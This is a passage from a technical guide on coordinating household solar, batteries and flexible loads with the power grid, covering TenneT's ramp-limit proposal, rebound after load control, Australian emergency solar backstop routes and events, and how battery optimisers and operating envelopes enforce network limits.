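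TenneT first responded to the swings by increasing the publication delay to five minutes on 3 December 2024. It had earlier sped up publication, as its *Onbalansprijssystematiek* (2022) records. By February the swings were somewhat smaller, but still larger than TenneT could comfortably manage. In the example, older figures reduce k by discouraging trading. But traders also know less about whether they are helping, and those who keep responding act on older information.

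The network companies then proposed a ramp limit for anything that responds to the published figures. A unit could change its output by at most 20 per cent of its maximum capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute if it is larger than 500 MW. TenneT chose 20 per cent to match the minimum speed of its own automatic reserves. Units that couldn't comply would have to stop responding to the figures. The limit would not apply when a unit follows a network operator's orders or when a company corrects its own position.

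The industry groups accepted that there was a problem but advised against the rule. They pointed out that it would be hard to prove why a battery had changed its output, since the same rapid change would be legal if it had another cause. Proving the cause is particularly difficult with small devices. The groups thought devices below 1 MW would be exempt, but the proposed text has no minimum size.

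The industry groups also argued that the limit would stop working as the fleet grows. At 20 per cent a minute, 1 GW of batteries can move by 200 MW a minute, but 5 GW can move by 1 GW a minute, which is as large as the swings that prompted the proposal. TenneT replied that the limit is a lasting solution because the market would no longer move faster than its reserves. The industry groups have the better argument, because equal percentages give equal speeds in megawatts only if the reserves are as large as the responding fleet.

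TenneT could stop publishing the figures, but it would then have to buy more balancing energy, which would leave less flexible capacity for other uses, such as relieving overloaded lines. Faster reserves would help only partly and would take a long time to introduce.

Another option is to publish the data almost immediately, so that traders can see the imbalance shrinking and stop in time. TenneT agreed that this could prevent overshoot but feared that companies would use the information to push the system the wrong way for profit. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026), written for Sweden, favours timely data and warns that price responses without it may overcorrect. A delay of a few minutes may be the worst option, because the figures are recent enough to trade on but too old to show what other traders have just done.

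### Rebound when the order ends

Turning off a water heater mostly postpones its consumption. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 water heaters normally draws 36 MW on a winter evening. If the operator turns them all off for three hours, they miss 108 MWh of heating. When the order ends, the heaters in every home that has used hot water switch on together. If the tanks recover the missing heat within an hour, the fleet draws its usual 36 MW plus another 108 MW, which is three times the original reduction, perhaps while supply is still short.

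The operator can release the heaters in groups. If the recovery takes four hours, the extra load averages about 27 MW, plus a little for the hot water people use while they wait. The households released last wait longest, so a fair scheme changes the order each time. With cars, the last group might also not have enough charge by morning.

EnergyHub used a similar method during the event itself, with about 10,000 thermostats. An ordinary switch-off produces a large cut in demand at first and a smaller one later. EnergyHub instead gave groups of thermostats different schedules. It cooled homes in advance between noon and 2 p.m., then delivered its largest cut in the middle hour of a three-hour event, as planned. A fleet managed this way cuts demand by less than its maximum because the groups never all reduce their use at once.

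Staggering the return of rooftop solar works after a curtailment order, but it would be harmful after a fault has briefly interrupted the panels, because it would prolong the shortfall. AEMO's 2026 risk review describes a much faster effect in this case, in which consumption recovers before the solar does. Operational demand then jumps, and power surges along the lines between regions. The jumps grow with the amount of solar and can make the grid less stable, but AEMO treats them as a medium-term problem and sees no immediate need to change inverter settings.

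### Packetised energy management

Packetised energy management staggers devices all the time, instead of only after an order. To run, a device must request a "packet" of energy from a coordinator. Each packet lets the device run for a short, fixed period, usually between one and ten minutes. The device sends requests at random times, but more often when it needs energy more urgently, for instance when the water in a water heater is getting cold. The coordinator accepts or refuses each request depending on the target load. When the packet ends, the device switches off and must send a new request to run again.

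Customers need some protection from repeated refusals. *A Model-Predictive Control Method for Coordinating Virtual Power Plants and Packetized Resources* (Amini, Khurram and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the scheme in which a device opts out when its temperature or stored energy goes outside set limits.

The devices ask at different times, so they are unlikely to start together. The coordinator can also estimate the fleet's total power in real time from the requests it has approved, which it couldn't do with a broadcast command.

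In December 2021, Almassalkhi and colleagues field-tested 223 electric water heaters in Vermont and the Carolinas. The heaters followed a frequency-regulation signal from PJM, a large American system operator, that changed every two to four seconds. They scored 92 per cent on PJM's performance measure, and a resource must score more than 75 per cent to be paid. Most thermal power stations score 80 to 90 per cent, and large batteries score 95 per cent or more. The coordinator needed only about 25 requests a minute. The test shows that water heaters can follow a demanding signal, but 223 are far too few to show how a fleet large enough to affect the grid would behave.

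The method also makes a fleet slower to respond in an emergency. Exchanging messages adds half a second to ten seconds of delay, and the coordinator can increase demand only as fast as devices ask to run. Shorter packets improve the response, but devices then switch on and off more often and exchange more messages. Every device also needs compatible software.

Opting out can bring back the rebound. If the coordinator refuses most requests for several hours, many tanks will get too cold at about the same time, opt out, and start heating without permission. The coordinator therefore has to track how much flexibility remains.

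Amini and colleagues showed the benefit of doing so in a laboratory simulation in which demand suddenly fell by 50 MW. A conventional controller sent 45 MW of the surplus into a half-full 45 MWh battery without accounting for how much energy it already held. After about 36 minutes the battery could take no more, and a generator had to reduce its output. A controller that planned ahead began reducing the battery's share after 13 minutes, and the battery and a simulated fleet of packetised devices kept contributing for more than an hour.

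### One supplier's mistake

On 19 August 2025, a software update at one forecasting company disturbed the frequency of the whole eastern Australian grid. Large wind and solar farms there can send AEMO their own forecasts of available output, and many buy these forecasts from specialist suppliers. WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (2025) quotes AEMO's finding that the update wrongly set the forecasts for 34 plants to zero.

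According to AEMO's quarterly frequency report, quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025), AEMO's system accepted the forecasts and gave the plants targets of 0 MW, so it scheduled other generation in their place. But many of the plants kept producing nearly as much as before, so the grid had too much power. At one point, their output exceeded their targets by about 1,700 MW.

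The frequency left its normal band at 11:52 and peaked at 50.21 Hz at 12:06. It took 1,139 seconds, or about 19 minutes, to settle back inside the band. When the supplier found the error and withdrew all its forecasts, AEMO's systems automatically switched to AEMO's own. AEMO also increased the reserves that lower the frequency. Afterwards the supplier changed how it releases software, and AEMO kept using its own forecasts for the affected plants until it was satisfied the risk had passed.

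This exact sequence could not happen with home batteries, because AEMO doesn't send each of them a target. An error on a manufacturer's or aggregator's platform would act more directly, since a false price could make the batteries themselves charge or discharge, whereas the wind and solar farms had mostly carried on as before. Matching the 1,550 MW surplus in AEMO's scheduling-error notice would take 310,000 batteries starting to discharge at 5 kW, or 155,000 switching from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW. Australia has enough home batteries for this, but they are divided among many companies, so the danger depends on how many any one platform comes to control.

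Recovery would probably be harder with home batteries than it was in August 2025, when AEMO had its own forecasts ready and could see what each plant was producing. AEMO has no substitute for an aggregator's optimiser and no live readings from most home batteries.

Companies can limit the damage by updating a few devices first. If a manufacturer updates 1 per cent of a fleet of 200,000 chargers and then waits a day, a mistake can affect at most 14 MW. But this also delays urgent security fixes, unless the company exempts them. Software can also reject implausible data, such as 34 forecasts that all fall to zero on the same morning, although a strict check might reject a real collapse in output during a storm. Using several suppliers reduces the share that any one mistake can affect, but it gives the operator more systems to test, and the suppliers may still depend on the same weather data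 or cloud service.

A device also needs a safe fallback for when its usual instructions fail, but fallbacks can create a new problem if many devices use them at once. Under AEMO's rules, a large plant must shut down if its internal communications fail for 30 seconds. AEMO warns that one shared failure could shut down several plants at once, removing more generation than the largest single loss it plans for. The plants reduce their output gradually instead of tripping, which lessens the shock. Home devices that fall back on a stored schedule need a similar ramp or a random delay, or they could all change their output at the moment the platform fails.

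## Choose how the order reaches the devices

AEMO cannot send a backstop order directly to a house, so it tells the transmission company to keep the region's demand above a threshold. The transmission company tells the distribution network operator, which has to find a way to reach the devices. The early steps are quick, and took three minutes in South Australia's emergency of March 2021. The route to the devices determines how long the last step takes and whether anyone can tell that it worked.

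The table compares seven routes, mostly with figures from AEMO's 2025 report on the emergency backstop.

| Route | Speed | Feedback | Coverage | Effect on customers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility control system (SCADA) | About 70 per cent of output gone within 10 minutes | Readings every few seconds | Solar systems above about 200 kW | Exports or all generation stop | Sites have already switched off because prices are low |
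| Internet, through a manufacturer platform | Minutes to more than six hours | Varies, and often arrives late | Most home systems under recent backstop rules | Usually only exports stop | Slow server or lost home internet |
| Internet, direct to the device | Minutes, depending on how often the device checks for orders | Regular readings from the site | Few devices so far | Usually only exports stop | Lost home internet or a faulty update |
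| Coded signal on the power line | Probably minutes | None from the device | New Queensland systems of 10 kVA or more | All generation stops | Missing or wrongly connected receiver |
| Smart meter | Depends on the meter's communications | Meter readings | Under a fifth of recent South Australian systems | The solar circuit switches off | Solar shares a circuit with other equipment |
| Raised voltage | 10 to 15 minutes | Only the total at the substation | Almost every home on an equipped substation | Solar trips, and batteries may too | Inverters switch on and off repeatedly |
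| Disconnected feeder | Target of under five minutes | Immediate, at the feeder | Everyone on the feeder | Total loss of supply | The feeder has stopped exporting by the time it is cut |

### Signals to individual sites

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the system of instruments and remote switches that a utility uses to run its substations. Since 2017, South Australia has required new solar systems that export 200 kilovolt-amperes (kVA, roughly the same as kW here) or more to connect to it. In seven emergencies from November 2022 to February 2024, these sites cut their combined output by more than 89 per cent, taking 18 minutes on average. The equipment costs too much for a house. The sites also had more than 150 MW of capacity but were generating 50 MW or less when the orders came, apparently because the owners had already switched off to avoid negative prices.

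Most home inverters already have an internet connection, so the cheapest way to reach them is usually through the manufacturer's platform. The network operator sends one command to the manufacturer's server (or telephones the company, under South Australia's older scheme), and the server relays it to thousands of homes over their own broadband. The server can become a bottleneck. AEMO found that, for four manufacturers in South Australia, 40 to 55 per cent of devices took one to three hours to respond, and another 10 to 15 per cent may have taken more than six. The network operator generally can't see inside the platform to find out why.

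A device can also connect directly to the network operator's server, bypassing the manufacturer's server. Few devices do this yet. Manufacturers told AEMO that direct connection has high upfront costs, partly because network operators interpret the same standard differently. It also makes the device's software more important, since an update could change how the device handles an order.

Queensland sends the order over the power lines. Equipment at a substation adds a coded tone to the 50-hertz supply, and a receiver at each house detects the code and disconnects the inverter. Utilities have used such signals to switch water heaters for more than 70 years. The signals work when the internet is down, and no server has to contact each home separately. But the receiver doesn't send a confirmation. To check that it works, the network operator has to visit the house or switch off every system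 on the substation at once, and audits have found many receivers missing or faulty. The method also can't block exports to the grid while letting a house use its own generation, because it can only order the inverter to stop generating entirely.

A smart meter can switch solar off if the solar system has its own circuit through the meter. South Australia introduced wiring rules for this in 2020, but many sites were exempt and installers found the rules confusing. AEMO estimates that fewer than 20 per cent of the systems installed since then would respond. The technology itself seems sound, since several companies achieved high response rates with it in real emergencies.

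### Raising the voltage or disconnecting a feeder

Two methods need no signal to the home. Inverters protect themselves against high voltage, and Australian standards require them to disconnect when the voltage, averaged over 10 minutes, exceeds a limit between 244 and 258 volts. A network operator can trigger this protection deliberately by raising the voltage at a substation slightly above its normal range. The averaging helps explain why the full response takes 10 to 15 minutes.

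SA Power Networks, South Australia's distribution network operator, fitted the equipment at 138 substations in six months in 2021, for A$9.1 million. On its page *Solar curtailment for minimum system demand events*, the company counts 139 substations and says they supply about 790,000 of its 900,000 customers, so the cost was about A$12 per customer supplied. The equipment is also useful on ordinary days, because lowering the voltage at noon makes room for more solar exports. SA Power Networks says a similar project could take 18 to 24 months under normal conditions. South Australia saved time partly by leaving out live measurement of the response.

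The size of the response varies by location. On 17 November 2022, demand rose by 12 MW at three of four substations AEMO examined, and by 0.9 MW at the fourth, which has a different layout and often has high voltage anyway.

Disconnecting a feeder is faster but cuts off everyone on it. By mid-2025 no Australian region had used it to deal with low demand, although network operators in South Australia and Victoria had prepared to. A network operator needs to know which feeders are currently exporting, and not every network measures this live. If cloud cut the solar output of the feeder in the earlier example from 6 MW to 4 MW while its customers still consumed 5 MW, disconnecting it would lower operational demand by 1 MW and make the emergency worse. The operator also has to protect people who depend on medical equipment at home.

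### One order through CSIP-AUS

Australian states are adopting a common set of messages, CSIP-AUS, for the internet routes. It is based on IEEE 2030.5, an international standard for communication between utilities and customers' devices. That standard has many optional parts, so Californian utilities and manufacturers wrote a narrower guide to it, the Common Smart Inverter Profile (CSIP). The Australian version adds limits on what a whole site may import or export. The *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (2025), from DEIP, a network of Australian government, market and industry bodies, describes how CSIP-AUS works.

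In a hypothetical house, the panels produce 5 kW while the household uses 2 kW, so the house exports 3 kW. Its "client" is the software that exchanges messages with the network operator's server. The client may run in the inverter, in a separate box in the house or on the manufacturer's platform.

To register, the client presents a digital certificate, which also supplies its identifier, and the server links this identifier to the house's connection point. The guide *CSIP IEEE 2030.5 Implementation* says the server should register only authorised devices and refuse others access to anything important. A capability test then checks that the house sends accurate readings and carries out a command.

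With **polling**, the client regularly checks the server for anything new, say every five minutes. If 200,000 clients poll at evenly spread times, the server has to answer about 670 requests a second. If they all poll on the hour and every five minutes after that, the server gets 200,000 requests at once. Manufacturer platforms can also subscribe to notifications of new orders, which arrive without polling.

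At noon, the network operator posts an export limit of zero for the next two hours. The client finds it at 12.03 and lowers the panels' output to 2 kW. If someone switches on a 2 kW kettle, the output can rise to 4 kW.

**Acknowledgement.** The client reports that it has received the order, then that it has started, and at 2 p.m. that it has finished.

**Telemetry.** The client also sends readings of the power at the house's grid connection. By about 12.10, these should show almost no export.

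An acknowledgement isn't proof that the power changed. If the client runs on a manufacturer's server, that server might accept the order before it reaches the inverter, so the operator should treat only power readings as proof. Passing a product test is also limited evidence, because BSGIP's *CSIP AUS Comms Client Test Procedures* (2023) mainly check communications and include only a limited set of tests of whether the client can produce a physical response.

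If the house loses its connection during the order, the client should keep following the order until 2 p.m. and then apply its fallback limit, which is stored in the device for when it can't reach the server. An early South Australian trial set this limit at 1.5 kW. In November 2022, the devices in that trial took an average of 3 minutes 27 seconds to respond, with polling every five minutes. They totalled less than 1 MW, so the result is weak evidence of how the servers would handle a large fleet.

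CSIP-AUS can also help with the problem of batteries under a zero-generation order. A generation limit applies to the net output of all the devices the client manages. In DEIP's example, a limit of 3 kW lets the panels produce 4 kW while the battery charges at 1 kW. If the same client manages both the panels and the battery, the battery can still charge from solar power under a limit of zero, but it can't discharge to supply the house.

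Stronger commands need more care. "De-energise" makes all managed devices stop generating and consuming, and "disconnect" electrically separates them from the grid. If a battery is charging from the grid at 5 kW during a midday surplus, either command removes 5 kW of useful demand. DEIP warns network operators that these commands could make the problem worse.

Adoption of CSIP-AUS varies by state. Wilson, writing for the Australian National University's energy systems centre, reports that South Australia has required compatible inverters since July 2023 and that Victoria has used the standard for its backstop on new systems since October 2024. Queensland offers it as an option. The first manufacturer to complete certification for version 1.2 did so in 2026, shortly before a mid-year deadline in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory.

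### OpenADR and the German gateway

OpenADR (Open Automated Demand Response) began in California as a way for utilities to send buildings notice of high prices and shortages. Its server sends an "event" with a start time, a duration and a signal, which may be a price, a power target or a level of urgency from 0 to 3. The customer's system determines how to respond and can opt out. A shop might respond to level 2 by dimming its lights and raising the thermostat. The customer's system can also send readings back to the server.

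OpenADR suits voluntary programmes and communication with aggregators, which know their own customers' devices. It is less suitable as the only channel for a backstop, because a signal such as "level 2" doesn't specify how many kilowatts a house may export, and an emergency order can't allow everyone to opt out. It can be used alongside IEEE 2030.5. A utility might use OpenADR to ask an aggregator for 20 MW, while the network operator uses IEEE 2030.5 to set limits the aggregator must respect.

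Germany's rules mainly address excess consumption on local networks. The rules under Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act, in force since January 2024, cover new heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioners and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kW from the grid. When a local line or transformer is at risk of overload, the distribution network operator may "dim" these devices but must normally leave each one at least 4.2 kW. The rest of the household's consumption is unaffected. In return, the owner pays lower network charges, and the network operator can't refuse or delay connecting the device because of a possible overload.

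The guaranteed minimum makes the effect on drivers easy to predict. An 11 kW charger dimmed to 4.2 kW for six hours still delivers about 25 kWh, enough for most daily driving. The minimum also limits how much load the network operator can remove. Dimming 100 such chargers from full power removes 680 kW and leaves 420 kW, which is still too much if the transformer has room for only 300 kW of charging.

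The order goes through a smart-meter gateway, a communications unit that meets security requirements set by Germany's federal information security office. A control box connected to the gateway passes the limit to the device or to the home's energy manager. Installation has been slow, and at the beginning of 2025 only a few per cent of German metering points had a gateway. Owners still get the lower charges while they wait, so the network operator may be giving a discount for control it doesn't yet have.

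Since February 2025, Germany has also limited most new small solar systems to exporting 60 per cent of their rated capacity until they have a gateway and a working control box. Until then, a 10 kW system can export at most 6 kW. A limit like this needs no communications and gives owners a reason to want the control equipment.

### South Australia on 14 March 2021

South Australia has tested several of these routes side by side. On 14 March 2021, repairs to a line in Victoria meant that one more fault could cut the state off from the rest of the grid, and AEMO wanted operational demand there to stay above 400 MW. AEMO's *Maintaining operational demand in South Australia on 14 March 2021* (2021) reports that cloud over Adelaide cleared, solar output rose, and demand fell below 400 MW at 1.43 p.m., reaching 347 MW at 2.05. AEMO kept forecasting a recovery, so its procedure did not trigger an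 order until 2.31.

SA Power Networks saw that an order was likely, so at about 2.20 it began by using the "relevant agents", the companies that households must appoint to control new solar systems. Nobody had used this route in an emergency before, and trying it first kept the better-known methods in reserve. From 2.38 the company also used SCADA and raised the voltage. Demand rose above 400 MW at 2.43, 12 minutes after AEMO's order.

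AEMO attributes 40 MW of the 71 MW cut to raised voltage (56 per cent), 17 MW to SCADA (24 per cent) and 14 MW to the agents (20 per cent).

The agents' 14 MW is less reliable than the other figures because it is the rated capacity of the systems they reported disconnecting, and few panels would have been at full output. SA Power Networks later began multiplying such figures by 0.73, which would reduce the 14 MW to about 10 MW and the total to 67 MW. AEMO's early announcement, *Solar PV curtailment initiative by SA Government supports the NEM*, also gave a total of 67 MW, including "more than 10 MW" from the agents and 40 MW from raised voltage at seven substations.

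The 40 MW is also an estimate, based on the solar capacity in the affected areas and the share of inverters that had tripped in field trials. As a rough check, the region's total demand rose by 59 MW between 2.31 and 2.45, close to the 57 MW that AEMO attributes to SCADA and voltage together. Cloud and consumption were also changing, so the agreement could be partly coincidence.

The rule requiring agents was less than six months old and applied only to new systems, whereas raised voltage affects inverters of any age. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents are an inherently weak route.

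### November 2022, and why raised voltage is a last resort

South Australia was separated from the rest of the grid for a week after a transmission tower failed on 12 November 2022. Storms also cut power to 163,000 customers and damaged telecommunications. SA Power Networks curtailed solar on six days, by an estimated 360 to 430 MW on 17 November. AEMO's *Trip of South East* (2023) estimates that raising the voltage delivered at least two-thirds of the curtailment. Its 2025 report gives a lower figure, at least 55 to 65 per cent, for the 2021 and 2022 events. AEMO thinks that without the raised voltage, it would probably have been unable to keep the state's system secure when solar output was high.

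The storm showed that the conditions that cause an emergency can also disrupt the internet route. Agents reported that 57 per cent of correctly installed systems responded on 13 November and 49 per cent on 14 November. The rate reached 82 per cent on 17 November, when most customers had power and communications again. Agents that used mobile networks generally did better than those that relied on home internet, although AEMO cautions that they may also have maintained their systems better. Raising the voltage needed only the link between the control room and the substations, which kept working.

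Suppose an operator needs a 200 MW cut from homes that are exporting 300 MW. At an 82 per cent response, a zero-export order delivers 246 MW. At 49 per cent it delivers 147 MW, and the operator has to find the other 53 MW elsewhere. Adding another manufacturer platform may not help if it uses the same broadband, so the backup needs to work without home internet.

Raised voltage does this well but has several disadvantages. When an inverter trips, the voltage at the house falls, and the inverter may then reconnect and push the voltage up again. AEMO estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of solar systems cycled this way, some every 10 to 20 minutes. They cycled at different times, so the total reduction held, but such fluctuations could interfere with a restart after a blackout.

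High voltage also disconnects equipment the operator wants to keep connected, because a network operator can't raise the voltage only for solar panels, or only for inverters known to behave badly. Home batteries were helping to steady South Australia's frequency during the week the state was cut off, and AEMO's early analysis suggested that curtailment may have reduced the capacity available from distributed batteries by up to 30 per cent.

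Wider use would carry a further risk, because suddenly losing many solar systems changes the grid's frequency. *Emergency PV backstop mechanism* (Khashei, Rajabpour and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect and whether it could trip still more systems. Raising the voltage in stages would reduce the effect but take longer. Raising the voltage often or for long periods could also damage customers' appliances.

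For these reasons, SA Power Networks now switches off large wind and solar farms first, then large commercial solar systems, then home solar systems it can reach over the internet, and raises the voltage only if that isn't enough. The Office of the Technical Regulator's *Technical Regulator Emergency Standards* (2021) require the company to keep voltage control available as a "scheme of last resort".

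A region starting now should probably follow the same order but build the last method early. AEMO expects signals to individual homes to take three to five years to work well, and equipping substations takes about two. A region can use voltage less as its other routes improve, but it should keep the equipment because a severe storm can disable the internet when the operator most needs to reach the devices.

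### When the off switch is itself a danger

A channel that can switch off a large fleet in an emergency can also do so by mistake or under an intruder's control. If an order wrongly removes 500 MW of solar generation at noon, the grid must absorb the loss as if a large power station had failed. A compulsory backstop increases this risk by connecting homes that might otherwise have stayed offline. The forecasting error of August 2025 shows that a bad software update can disturb the whole eastern Australian grid even without an intruder.

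But leaving out the backstop would not remove the danger, because manufacturers already use their platforms to command and update devices, and aggregators use them to trade. Those channels would still exist, and the operator would have fewer ways to respond if one of them failed. It is better to build the backstop's channel so that one mistake or stolen password can do only limited damage.

The server and the device should authenticate each other before exchanging orders, and the network operator should be able to cancel either one's credentials. This keeps strangers out but doesn't stop an authorised person from choosing the wrong region, or an intruder from using that person's account. Each account should therefore control only the devices its user needs, and an order to a whole fleet should need a second person's approval. That approval is probably worth the delay if it takes one minute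 of a 15-minute response.

The device can also reject extreme commands. It might accept only export limits between zero and its approved maximum, make every order expire after a few hours unless the operator renews it, and change its output gradually. If 500 MW of solar must shut down steadily over at least 10 minutes, the loss is at most 50 MW a minute, which gives reserves time to respond and the operator time to cancel. To meet a 15-minute target, a 10-minute ramp has to start within five minutes. A region that needs a faster response could allow a faster ramp for a small part of the fleet.

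Dividing the fleet limits the damage further. *Design and Implementation of a Secure Virtual Power Plant* (Johnson, Flicker and colleagues, 2017) proposes separate groups of devices, so that an intruder who gains access to one can't control the others. Dividing a 500 MW fleet into ten equal groups would limit a single intrusion to 50 MW. However, the groups offer little protection if one manufacturer's server commands them all.

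Some settings should be especially hard to change remotely. SA Power Networks has planned to extend CSIP-AUS to read and correct inverter settings over the internet. Many inverters have the wrong settings, and correcting them remotely would be much cheaper than visiting each house. But these settings determine when an inverter disconnects during a fault, so a mistaken change could go unnoticed until the next fault. It would be safer if inverters rejected values outside the technical standard and the network operator tried each change on a small group of inverters first.

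Finally, the device needs a safe default that doesn't depend on the server. Raising the voltage can stop solar panels that don't respond to an order, but it can't restart panels that a false order has switched off. If the network operator has to shut down a compromised server, the false order should expire and the inverters should return gradually to their stored limits without a new message.

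## Make the optimising software respect limits and orders

An order that reaches a home battery still has to change what the battery does. The optimiser already has a plan, usually a profitable one, and a badly designed optimiser treats the order as another cost to weigh against the evening price. Whether the order is binding depends on where the designer puts it in the calculation.

### A small battery problem

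Take the 13.5 kWh battery from the earlier example, and suppose it can charge or discharge at up to 5 kW. The optimiser divides the day into 96 quarter-hours. For each one it chooses how fast to charge (c) or discharge (d) and how much of the available solar power to use (s), and these choices determine what the house imports (m) or exports (e). It looks for the cheapest plan:

minimise the sum of [buying price × m(t) − selling price × e(t)] × ¼ hour

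The plan has to satisfy these conditions in every quarter-hour:

- Power limits: 0 ≤ c(t) ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ d(t) ≤ 5
- State of charge: x(t+1) = x(t) + [0.95 c(t) − d(t) ÷ 0.95] × ¼
- Storage limits: 1.35 ≤ x(t) ≤ 12.15
- Power balance: m(t) − e(t) = household use − s(t) + c(t) − d(t)
- Operating envelope: m(t) ≤ M(t) and e(t) ≤ E(t)

Here x is the stored energy in kWh. The battery loses 5 per cent of the energy when charging and another 5 per cent when discharging, or about 10 per cent over the round trip, and stays between 10 and 90 per cent full. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same storage limits and adds a cost for battery wear. Wear rises steeply with the depth of each cycle. In the paper's model, one cycle that uses half the capacity does about twice the damage of two cycles that use a quarter each.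 An order to discharge deeply therefore costs the owner something even if the energy price is good.

The operator's order enters the optimisation through M and E. A zero-export order from noon to two o'clock sets E(t) to zero for eight quarter-hours, and the optimiser has to find a new plan. If the panels can produce 5 kW and the household uses 3 kW, the optimiser can store the other 2 kW or reduce the panels' output, without the operator having to choose. If the order arrives at nine in the morning, the optimiser can also delay charging so that the battery has room at noon.

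### Constraints, penalties and a separate check

The envelope above is a hard constraint, so the optimiser rejects any plan that breaks it, however profitable. If the designer instead adds a penalty to the cost, the limit can fail when prices spike. Suppose the house may export 3 kW, and the software counts a penalty of A$1 for each kWh above that. At an evening price of 40 cents a kWh, the penalty exceeds the revenue from the extra export, so the optimiser keeps to the limit. At A$20 a kWh, exporting 2 kW too much for an hour earns A$40 and incurs a penalty of only A$2, so the optimiser breaks the limit. The same incentive applies to every other battery on the street at that moment.

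Penalties are suitable for preferences. The fleet controller that Bahwal and colleagues tested treats its power and energy limits as hard constraints, but only penalises failing to meet the grid's needs. It therefore can't plan to overfill its batteries, but it can deliver less than the grid needs if the other penalties are large enough. Anyone who wants an operator's order to be binding should check whether the software treats it as a hard constraint or only penalises ignoring it.

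Designers of learning software often prefer penalties because strict limits leave the software little room to explore. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), for example, replaces hard limits on voltage and line current with a weighted penalty. A heavier weight makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues trained a neural network with penalties and simulated it on a year of data from ten household batteries. The network broke the limits on 457 of 3,650 battery-days, or about one in eight.

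A separate check can catch these failures by replacing the optimiser's command with the nearest one that the limits allow. With only one limit, this means clipping the command, so under a 3 kW export limit a 5 kW export command becomes 3 kW. In the same simulation, a check of this kind corrected all 457 failures at negligible cost.

A check on the software's commands enforces only the limits its designer included. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) describes a check that clips commands to the heat pump and the car charger but passes battery commands through unchanged. It helps to keep the house warm and the car ready, but it wouldn't enforce an export limit on the battery.

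A command can also be safe now but cause problems later. A battery charging at full power to obey a midday order may fill up hours before the order ends and then be unable to comply. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a similar problem in a simulated house with a battery and a heat pump. The controller may enter only states from which it can get back within the limits in one time step. For a four-hour order, the check would have to extend four hours ahead.

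Hard constraints have a weakness too, because sometimes no plan satisfies them. If the import limit is 5 kW, the battery is empty and the household is using 6 kW to cook and heat water, the solver reports that no solution exists and returns no plan. The designer has to decide beforehand what the system should do in that case. A reasonable rule is to stop charging the car and the battery, turn off the water heater if that isn't enough, and report any remaining excess. Continuing with the previous plan would be dangerous, since it predates the order.

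The safest design puts the operator's order into the plan as a hard constraint and also checks each command just before the device carries it out. The check should run in the house and use the meter at the grid connection, and updates to the optimiser should not be able to change it. It should also report every changed command to the optimiser, so that the next plan starts from the right state of charge.

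### Dividing one line between two houses

The network operator has to choose the envelope's limits before any software can obey them. Suppose two houses share a line, and the voltage at its far end is 240 V when neither exports. The limit is 253 V, so they have 13 V to share. Each kilowatt from the near house raises the voltage at the far end by 0.8 V. Each kilowatt from the far house raises it by 1.6 V because the power travels through more wire. If n and f are their exports in kilowatts:

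0.8n + 1.6f ≤ 13

The near house has a 10 kW inverter. Three ways of dividing the 13 V give these limits:

| Rule | Near house | Far house | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exports | 5.4 kW | 5.4 kW | 10.8 kW |
| Equal shares of the voltage rise | 8.1 kW | 4.1 kW | 12.2 kW |
| Largest total export | 10.0 kW | 3.1 kW | 13.1 kW |

For each kilowatt less that the far house exports, the near house can export two more. Equal treatment therefore loses 2.3 kW of solar power that the line could have carried. If the near house had a larger inverter, the rule that maximises the total would let it export up to 16.25 kW and allow the far house no exports.

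*Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets With Uniform Pricing* (2025) uses this kind of division to calculate envelopes, splitting a shared network limit into one share per customer. Each customer has to respect only their own share. This lets the two houses act independently, but some capacity goes unused. With equal limits, the near house may export only 5.4 kW even when the far house is exporting nothing and the line has room for 10 kW. Recalculating the limits every few minutes recovers part of the unused capacity.

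Forecast errors can waste more solar power. Some methods cap each home's exports at the amount it requests. A home that requests 3 kW because cloud is forecast might have to waste solar power when the sky clears, even if the line could carry more. *Prosumer-Centric Flexible Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Low-Voltage Distribution Networks* (Mishra, Hota and colleagues, 2026) proposes more flexible limits to avoid this, though the results are somewhat less optimal.

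Rhodes and Mathieu (2026), in *Economic Fairness of Operating Envelopes for Distributed Energy Resource Aggregations*, studied the trade-off on a larger simulated line with solar at 55 locations. The rule that maximises total exports allowed 22.43 units, but most locations away from the substation could export nothing. Giving every location the same limit reduced the total to 11.82. A compromise called proportional fairness, which gives the houses in the two-house example equal shares of the voltage rise, allowed 15.68.

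They suggest separating the limits from the payments. An aggregator would use the unequal limits, earn more from the larger total, and share the extra income, which they call the "fairness surplus". In one version, the aggregator pays each customer as if the limits had been equal, then divides the surplus in proportion to the actual limits. If a kilowatt always has the same value, the two houses would receive payment for 7.2 kW and 6.0 kW, compared with 5.4 kW each under equal limits.

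The size of the gain in their study is less certain than the principle, because they tightened the network's limits to create congestion, looked at a single congested period, and put six sites with about ten times the usual capacity next to the substation, where unequal limits help most. The method also needs an aggregator that controls many of the homes on the line, and network companies willing to share data with it.

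Payment works less well for flexible loads than for solar panels, whose owners lose only money when the panels are switched off. If an air conditioner can't run, the house gets hot. Rhodes and Mathieu suggest that export limits could be unequal, with compensation, while import limits stay physically fair. This seems the best of the available rules, and it needs to apply only when the line is congested, which is usually a small part of the year.

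### Reserve room in the battery beforehand

An envelope limits power, but storage also runs out of energy or space. A battery with 4 kWh of free space that charges at 5 kW is full after:

4 kWh ÷ 5 kW = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes

The operator's display might show that a battery can charge at 5 kW at noon but not at all at 12.48. For the earlier requirement of 200 MW over four hours, 40,000 such batteries would provide enough power, but they would be full after 48 minutes. Storing the full 800 MWh would take 200,000 of them. They could all charge at 1 kW, or five groups of 40,000 could take turns at 5 kW.

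The optimiser has to keep this room free before the order comes. If the owner has promised to absorb r kilowatts for H hours, the designer can add one more constraint to the battery problem:

x(t) ≤ 12.15 − r × H

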